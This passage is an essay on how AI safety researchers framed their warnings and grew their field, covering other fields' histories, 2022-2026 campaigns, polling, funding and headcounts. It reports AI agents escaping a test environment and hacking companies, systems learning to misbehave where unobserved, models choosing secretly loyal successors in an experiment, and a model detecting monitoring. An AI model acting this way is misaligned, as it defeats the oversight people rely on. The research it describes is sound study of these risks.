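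A short deadline makes waiting look worse. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in four years and only work finished before then matters. Without a delay, the field does 100 + 130 + 169 + 220 = 619 years of work, half of it useful. If it spends the first two years on the framing instead of research, it does only 100 + 130 = 230 years of work. Even if all of that is useful, it is less than the 309 useful years the field would have had without the delay. With ten years left, about 89% of the work done after the same delay would have to be useful for waiting to break even.

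The case for restraint is strongest when people have plenty of time and can't correct a bad first impression. The warnings on LessWrong were mostly about the bad first impression, but many of the people who feared it also expected AI fairly soon, which counts against waiting. Under Ord's forecasts, there was enough time for a pause to make sense, but he wanted to use that time mainly to grow the field.

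The example also gives the leaders more control than anyone had. MIRI could stop explaining itself, but Musk, newspapers and AI companies kept talking about the danger, and new people kept joining. A group that keeps quiet may then only be leaving the framing to others. No one had measured what share of recruits did useful work, either. The reviewer for donors complained in 2018 that money and respectability had brought in a considerable amount of poor research, including many papers that amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics". That suggests the share was a real problem, but it does not show whether the figure was nearer 50% or 80%.

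### Cryonics, nanotechnology and bioethics

In 2017 Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, looked at how other fields that had faced the same choice grew. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* covers eight fields, including two that hardly grew.

One of these is cryonics, in which companies preserve people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by 2017 companies had preserved only about 250 people. The other is molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build things by bonding atoms together precisely. When the American government funded nanotechnology on a large scale, most of the work was in chemistry and materials science, and Drexler and his ideas were largely left out.

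Muehlhauser noticed that both fields had addressed the general public before doing much technical work. The attention they received, which was plentiful, annoyed scientists in neighbouring fields, who thought it should go to research with better evidence. Some of these scientists also wrongly believed that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. Advocates of both ideas made things worse by being dismissive of cryobiology and chemistry, the fields where they could most naturally have found recruits and funding.

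Cryobiologists then tried to keep cryonics practitioners out. According to a history by a supporter of cryonics, the cryobiologists called the practitioners frauds until the practitioners threatened to sue, and changed the rules of a professional society to stop them from joining. The cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only company that made suitable storage vessels, and asked California's regulator of funeral directors to investigate. Muehlhauser warned that this account might be biased.

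In 2013, Yudkowsky cited nanotechnology as a reason not to count on academics. Muehlhauser's account suggests instead that nanotechnology's advocates might have done better if they had started with technical work and treated chemists with more respect. But he was very unsure that either mistake made much difference. Advocates of both fields promised things that most experts thought were impossible or very far off, and that could be enough to explain why the fields stayed small.

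Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, grew quickly. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants raised new questions, and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated, damaged trust in the profession. Doctors mostly saw these questions as a distraction from practising medicine, but theologians and philosophers began to study them full-time and were ready when government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s.

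Philanthropists paid for much of the early growth of bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation provided early money for the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, which held workshops and started the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation funded another institute in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimated that philanthropists spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s to the end of the 1970s, and that this money probably played a major part in completely changing medical ethics. He thought the funders had mostly done the obvious things and been lucky with the results.

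One historian he quotes says that none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey in 1972 required a course in medical ethics, while 84% required one by 1984. Doctors had written no textbooks for such courses because there had been no market, so teachers used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a book by two early bioethicists. Generations of medical students learned to discuss ethics in terms of its four principles: autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

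This is the best evidence among Muehlhauser's cases that a field's first framing can last. It also shows why people disagree about whether to wait. A critic of the four principles would say that bioethicists should have been more careful before writing the textbooks. But the early bioethicists were so influential because they were ready when courts and commissions needed them, and if they had waited, somebody else might have written the textbooks. In Europe, where medical societies kept their authority over ethics, bioethicists had much less influence.

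The American conservative legal movement, which wanted to move courts and law schools to the right, shows that a movement can recover from early mistakes. Its first public-interest law firms were organised by region and depended on local businessmen, who tended to drop their principles when these cost them money. In 1980 a report for one of the movement's funders criticised nearly everything the movement was doing. Foundations changed what they paid for, and a second generation of law firms took important cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them. Most of the improvement came from new organisations, though, so even here the people who had made the mistakes were slow to change.

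Muehlhauser studied only bioethics thoroughly, and even there he said his summary might be substantially wrong. He called his other case studies quicker and more impressionistic. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI safety and partly because he could find good histories of them, so they aren't a fair sample of young fields. Two of his cases, environmentalism and animal advocacy, grew mostly through many small donors, so early popular support doesn't always hold a movement back.

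By 2017 AI safety had made both of the mistakes he found in nanotechnology. It had reached the public through a bestseller and talk of demons before it had much technical work, and Yudkowsky had been openly dismissive of academics. Some machine-learning researchers regarded its supporters as cranks. But thousands of people, including leading AI researchers, signed the 2015 letter, and Amodei and colleagues could publish work on safety problems from inside Google. Machine-learning researchers had a reason to listen that chemists never had in Drexler's case, because their own systems were improving every year.

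## Addressing the public and governments, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months millions of people had used the kind of system that safety researchers had been arguing about. For two decades these researchers had mostly tried to reach mathematicians, programmers and rich donors. Many now turned to the public and to governments, partly because people were suddenly willing to listen and partly because some researchers had lost hope of solving alignment in time.

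### From recruiting to campaigning

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Russell, Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, followed by tens of thousands of others. The institute's 2015 letter had been mild enough for research leaders at the big companies to sign, but none of the leading companies announced a pause in response to the new one.

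Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that governments should ban large training runs worldwide, with no end date, and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. His article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. The statement recommended no policy, so people who wanted to stop AI could sign it along with people racing to build it.

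In 2018 MIRI gave up trying to persuade anyone, but in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communications before research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until they understood such systems far better. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

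MIRI's leaders no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. In autumn 2023 most of its researchers answered an internal poll, and their median forecast for AGI was nine years away. Outsiders had also reacted better than the leaders expected. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum on AI by asking the guests, who included MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had ranked AI as the danger that governments were least able to understand.

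MIRI still thought the new plan was very unlikely to work, but more likely to work than any other plan it knew. One staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI was best at research, and that technical arguments to officials and company leaders would achieve more than philosophical arguments to the public. An outside critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research.

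In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and that nobody understands what the numbers do. They say a superintelligence made this way would probably want strange things no one intended, and humanity would die as a side effect of it getting them. They call for an international treaty to stop the work. Yudkowsky and colleagues made the same argument about indifference in 2010, but the institute then thought a restrictive treaty would be too hard to enforce.

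### A letter from inside the companies

By 2026 some of the loudest warnings came from people who built the systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists the events of that spring and summer. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly twenty years. In June it called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause and disclosed that its AI wrote more than 80% of its code. In July OpenAI reported that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies.

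A week after that report, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. Amodei signed it. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the total at more than 1,200 a day later.

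The employees' letter asked for less than the 2023 letter. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes its request that the American government support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The employees wanted the world to be able to slow down, an ability much like the off switch that MIRI regarded as second best. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying in a statement that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

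This caution helps explain why so many people could sign and keep their jobs. It also let readers conclude that the signatories saw no need to slow down yet, although some may have thought otherwise. Campaigners had already quarrelled over this kind of gap between what people believed privately and what they asked for publicly.

### The dispute over candour

*Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy*, an October 2023 post by Gabe and Connor Leahy, accused much of the AI safety community of misleading the public. Leahy ran Conjecture, an alignment company. The post describes reasoning that the two had repeatedly heard from researchers, investors and politicians, who said that it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that this wouldn't happen. On this view, anyone who called for a stop would look extreme and lose influence over more modest measures, so it was better to campaign for those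 measures and keep quiet about the rest, without saying anything false.

Leahy and Gabe answered that hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false is lying, whatever the motive. They also thought it was bad strategy. When they told politicians that AI development should stop, they heard that most safety experts disagreed, because the experts who agreed had not said so. Each person who kept quiet made it harder for the next one to speak. People who complained that public opinion limited what they could say were, in this case, helping to create that limit by staying silent.

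Leahy and Gabe's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to make its models more powerful only while its safety measures keep up. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, presented this as a middle way between a moratorium and doing nothing. According to Leahy and Gabe, many people who praised such policies in public believed in private that a saner world would stop altogether. They wanted leading organisations to say so, and to add that otherwise there was "more than a 10% chance" that everyone would die.

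The most popular reply objected to the word "lying". Its writer pointed out that most people don't use the word for leaving something out, and that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Another commenter thought people were using this quibble about style to avoid the substance.

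The minimum-wage example works as long as the campaigner admits to wanting $20 when asked. Leahy and Gabe were complaining about people who let others think $15 was their ideal, and their critics had less to say about that narrower point. One of the two returned to the objection in *on lies and liars*. A critic had argued that witnesses in court swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, so leaving something out can't be lying. But courts ask for the whole truth because an omission can mislead a jury as badly as a lie.

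OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agreed that people who conceal their full beliefs make honesty harder for everybody else, but thought that "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. She had once made nearly the same complaint, and had grown more sympathetic to people working with the government after moving to Washington. The post that used those words had its own framing problem, because it accused the people it hoped to persuade of lying.

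Some of the candour it asked for came three years later. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought no company had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Leahy and Gabe had predicted that open statements would lead to open coordination against the race. By December many people agreed that the race was dangerous, but there was no binding limit on it.

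### Warnings that feed a race

Even someone who intends to be completely honest has to decide what to explain first. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* describes how this can go wrong. You want to persuade a friend that AI will be very powerful and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. You start with the first claim because it is easier to understand and the friend won't care about the second without believing it. The friend believes you and, before you can explain the danger, sets out to make sure that the right people build AI before the wrong ones do.

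Karnofsky contrasted a competition frame, in which what matters is who builds powerful AI, with a caution frame, in which everyone could lose, including whoever builds it. People who accept the competition frame will want to speed up the best company or country and be tough on its rivals, while those who accept the caution frame will want to slow down and build trust with them. Karnofsky was drawn to both frames but expected people to overrate competition. He worried most about governments, especially national security officials, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries.

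Karnofsky therefore advised against telling people only that powerful AI is important and may come soon. He also advised against telling them that AI is dangerous without explaining how, or while explaining only the dangers that are easy to grasp. "Dangerous" also suggests "powerful", so this message can start the same race. And people who worry only about an easy problem may relax once somebody solves it. For example, developers might train their systems until the alarming incidents stop, without realising that the systems have only learned to misbehave where nobody will catch them. Karnofsky compared this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during the sport's crackdown on drugs because he was unusually good at hiding them.

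He wanted people to explain why an AI could harm its own makers and why reassuring tests might mislead. He thought a listener should be able to defend the idea in a detailed argument, a standard close to Vaughan's advice about fidelity. He thought slogans such as "AI development should be illegal!" could do more harm than good.

Karnofsky said he had seen the story of the friend happen in several important cases, but he didn't name any. Altman's decision to start OpenAI resembles the story only in part, because he had already explained in public that the danger lay in indifference. He understood the caution frame and chose to compete anyway. The American government is a better match. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the country couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". His remarks express the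 competition frame almost purely, but they don't prove that warnings about AI led the government to adopt it, since governments also race to develop technologies that nobody has called dangerous.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is as short as a slogan, but it does well by Karnofsky's standard in one respect. A reader who remembers only the title still knows that winning the race wouldn't help.

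### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics thought any talk of extinction was a mistake, however accurate. In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement, *Nature* published an editorial arguing that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates such risks, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The harms that concern these critics include biased decisions, false information and fake pornography. Some add that talk of a distant catastrophe suits technology companies because it draws attention away from what their products do now.

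In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this objection with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. These 10,800 people each took part only once. Participants outside the control group read five news headlines with their opening lines, all about AI's catastrophic risks, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

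Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should rate these harms lower than the control group did.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first study, and by 0.25 in the third. When participants in the third study answered the same question on a scale from 1 to 10, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

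Ratings of immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The capability rating rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a less certain 0.12 in the third. The exception was in the second study, where people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and in the larger third study the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, testing at the usual 5% level would still make three or four look true, so a single result that doesn't repeat is weak evidence.

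All the groups in the third study also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The fear that stories about extinction will crowd out worries about bias or lost jobs therefore seems wrong, at least for newspaper readers in the short term. But participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas real coverage goes on for years. The experiments also measured what ordinary people worry about, so a critic could accept all the results and still argue that extinction has taken up ministers' time, researchers' careers and donors' money that should have gone to present harms.

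### Concern and willingness to act

Campaigners have a different reason to hesitate before warning of extinction, which is that the warning may not lead anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and in October 2025 showed them to 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. This forced them to choose between messages, whereas simple ratings would have let them rate every message highly.

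Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology: people avoid thinking about their own death and defend themselves against reminders of it, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. On this view, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is poor because it catches people's attention and then makes them push the idea away. The film *The Day After* (1983), which showed a nuclear war, is a counterexample because it did influence the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima and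 that many remembered bombed cities.

The test only compares messages with one another, so the extinction messages might still move some people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Respondents only said which message was more compelling, which is easier than signing or writing anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The winning theme may therefore be better at worrying people than at getting them to act.

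Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, which is the danger that Yudkowsky had been describing since 2001.

In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. When asked what American companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

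In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which 64% thought AI was moving too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Bessent's argument seems to have much more influence inside the government than outside it, as Karnofsky would have predicted.

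But these questions were all about AI, and people could tell a pollster that it should slow down without giving anything up. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries about AI and other problems. They ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Around 60% of people in several polls said they were worried about losing control of AI, yet few searched the internet for "AI extinction", even when the pause letter and the extinction statement were in the news. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

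Those figures predate the escapes and resignations of 2026, and AI may matter more to voters now. It has entered elections mainly through local and personal concerns. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres became a prominent subject in the autumn campaigns. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, quotes the Democratic senator Chris Murphy urging his party to campaign on data centres, the industry's political money, and protecting workers and children.

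Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over jobs and children will lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks. It might, since a government that has learned to inspect AI companies for one purpose can do it for another. But Karnofsky didn't want people to hear only about the dangers that are easy to understand. People who campaign to protect children from chatbots may be satisfied when companies add an age check, and workers may be satisfied with retraining. Neither measure does anything about an AI that resists correction, so the message that recruits the most people may lead them to work on a different problem.

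### Warnings from people with something to sell

Many of the warnings in 2026 came from companies that were making money from AI, which gave politicians another reason to dismiss them. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei published a call for government oversight, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported at least its general direction. According to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026), Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. At the end of the month the companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves.

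On 30 November Amodei tried again with a more detailed plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes its main proposals: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, government power to block training or release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next. On the same day Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call, there were no new laws.

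Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were using regulation to keep out competitors. He reasoned that audits and evaluators are a fixed cost. If they cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, but a startup with $20 million would spend half. Sacks also thought the plan couldn't work for the many small, specialised models that businesses now use. Congress could exempt those, but VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that anyone can download and alter.

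Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly who wants stricter rules, accused the companies of nearly the opposite. He said technology companies often take one position in public and pay lobbyists to push the reverse, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory audits in Massachusetts and other states. Both complaints could be correct if the companies want regulation in general but resist any rule they haven't written. Anthropic's own draft bill included a limit on state AI laws, though the company had mostly opposed such limits, and defined a catastrophe as an incident that kills at least 50 people. According to Curi, the backlash was so strong that one of Anthropic's policy officials retracted parts of the bill.

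Self-interest can't explain the warning's origin, because the Singularity Institute was making it in 2001, when it had no product to protect and the companies didn't exist. Coxon gave up his job. Amodei also writes in his essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks, which is a greater sacrifice than writing an essay. But all the companies were still building more powerful models, and a regulation can be both necessary and profitable for the people who propose it.

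Defenders of the founders have argued that a warning carries more weight when it comes from the head of an AI company, and that governments would be less likely to act if the industry's leaders had all laughed at the risk. Others reply that famous scientists already knew the arguments and started to take them seriously when they saw what the systems could do. On that view, the founders mainly made those systems arrive sooner.

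In Washington the founders' position seems to have hurt them. Lawmakers told Curi that executives switch between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. The Republican senator Bernie Moreno complained of Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary", while the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna said that nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who are among those best placed to describe the danger. Almost exactly the same share worried about human survival.

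### Warnings as training data

The earlier costs of bad framing came from how people reacted to it. A newer worry is that AI systems also learn from the warnings. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. That collection includes thirty years of stories, essays and research papers about machines that deceive people and seize power. When a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may predict that an AI assistant behaves like those machines.

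In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models from scratch on different collections of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading commercial systems have, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out about 9% of the documents, removing nearly everything about AI, along with stories about hostile thinking machines. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AIs behaving badly in one model's training text and well in the other's. These documents imitated news articles, research papers, science fiction and other kinds of writing.

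The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor, and can make it loyal to the goals the developers specified or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers wrote artificial documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios and kept another 1,503 separate to check whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table gives the share of bad choices before any further training.

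| Text used in pretraining | Matched questions | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make a model choose worse, since removing it cut bad choices by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter removed science fiction and everyday news as well as warnings from safety researchers, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Adding more stories about bad AIs raised the share of bad choices by only six points on the matched questions and had no effect on the others. A model choosing at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, and even the worst result was close to that.

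The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to questions the documents didn't cover. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. So developers could add more writing about AIs that face such choices and act well, and may not need to reduce the amount of writing about the danger.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, of the kind commercial models get before release. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly on 34% of the matched questions, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model given extra stories about misbehaving AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, reversing the earlier result. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has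 learned to represent it clearly. But the harm did last in other versions of the experiment, which added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining.

These are early results from small models. The models chose between two written options, which is very different from working alone for hours with access to a computer. The researchers had the resources to train each model only once, and they left out several methods that leading companies now use after pretraining. The good examples also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

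Developers can add the good examples late, so the remedy requires fairly little training. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of training chose badly 15% of the time, compared with 13% for one trained on them throughout. Tice and colleagues would still filter out some material, such as detailed discussions of how researchers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model trained on it might detect when someone was monitoring it.

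## Who came to work on the problem, 2022 to 2026

In 2012 the Singularity Institute thought it needed a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians. In September 2026 the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was on course to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in a single year. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) also describes an initial $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on the subject. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

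Able people did come to work on the problem, and the work received large amounts of funding. It is harder to say how many people came, what they work on, and whether they came because of the warnings.

### Counting people and papers

In September 2025, one person estimated that about 600 people were working full-time on technical safety research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same person had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. They found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited the organisations' websites and guessed how many staff worked on safety. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 rises by 21% a year, which would double the field in less than four years.

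These figures are rough. A researcher at Russell's centre in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 on the list. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people worked on risks from very powerful AI. The list also leaves out many Chinese groups, and academics who study safety without calling it that.

Safety staff at the companies are the hardest to count. The list includes 15 technical safety researchers and 10 people working on governance at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that four leading AI companies had about 373 safety staff in total, about 200 of them at OpenAI. The two counts probably use very different definitions of safety work. Even by Olson's higher count, safety staff made up only about 3.4% of the companies' employees.

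Published papers are easier to count. A group of researchers used a language model to identify AI safety papers from the titles and abstracts of every paper accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019.

| Year | Share about safety | Number about safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
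| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

What counts as "safety" is unclear here too, but the same model applied the same rules to every year, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

The papers' subjects give some idea of whether the original message survived. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Another 286 are about red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Only 34 are mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems, and nine are about how to use a model safely when it might be working against its users. Interpretability could help with these last two problems, and researchers publish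 much of their work on them outside the big conferences. Still, someone who joined the field through these conferences would mostly see work on other problems.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers, puts Coefficient's 2025 total at $409 million because it combines two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. The bulletin's figures for all the main funders total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. By comparison, the 37 grants of 2015 came to about $7 million.

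Those totals count some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and many of the entries are guesses. The second-largest figure for 2026 is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. That figure is based on the foundation's statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants, with more to come. By November the foundation had not published a list of those grants.

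Governments now pay for safety research as well, though philanthropy probably still gives much more. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history built from 323 documented events, concludes instead that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It records $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million from another British agency, $36.5 million from Canada and about $20 million each from Australia and America's National Science Foundation. But it counts only individual grants with a public record. Those grants total about $335 million from all funders between 2024 and the middle of 2026, less than Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone.

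The companies don't publish what they spend on their own safety staff. If each of Olson's 373 people cost $500,000 a year, an illustrative figure, the total would be about $190 million a year, excluding computing. Companies have also started to support outside researchers. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

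A few donors were convinced early and paid for the institutions that recruited everyone else, so money often came into the field before able people did, the reverse of the order expected in the argument for publicity. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been involved for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new converts. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2026 Moskovitz and Tallinn also paid for the main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $63 million of grants. Convincing Tallinn about 15 years earlier was worth far more to the field than convincing an ordinary reader.

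Much more money may come from people who built the technology. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports a projection that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, the total would be about $37 billion a year, though only part would go to AI safety.

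The technology site TNW objects that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices. Coefficient has tried to limit one such conflict by giving away its stakes in the AI companies it invests in, normally to a malaria charity, but that doesn't help if its donors' fortunes are in AI shares.

### Training programmes

Many newcomers enter through fellowships, which pay them to do a few months of research with an experienced mentor. The best known is MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London. MATS says in its advertisement *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that it has trained 446 fellows in four years, and that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field.

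The 80% figure is close to an earlier one. utilistrutil (2024), in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, reported that 78% of survey respondents were doing alignment research or closely related work. But only 72 people answered, or 46% of alumni of the first four programmes. These figures imply that there were about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they were doing such work. The true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing it, and 90% if all of them were. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer its surveys. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a later survey with 123 respondents, warns that engaged and successful alumni were heavily over-represented.

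A smaller follow-up, *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, avoids some of this problem by looking at one group soon after it finished. Of the 36 scholars who stayed on for extra months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some safety work. But MATS had already picked these people twice, for the programme and then for the extension.

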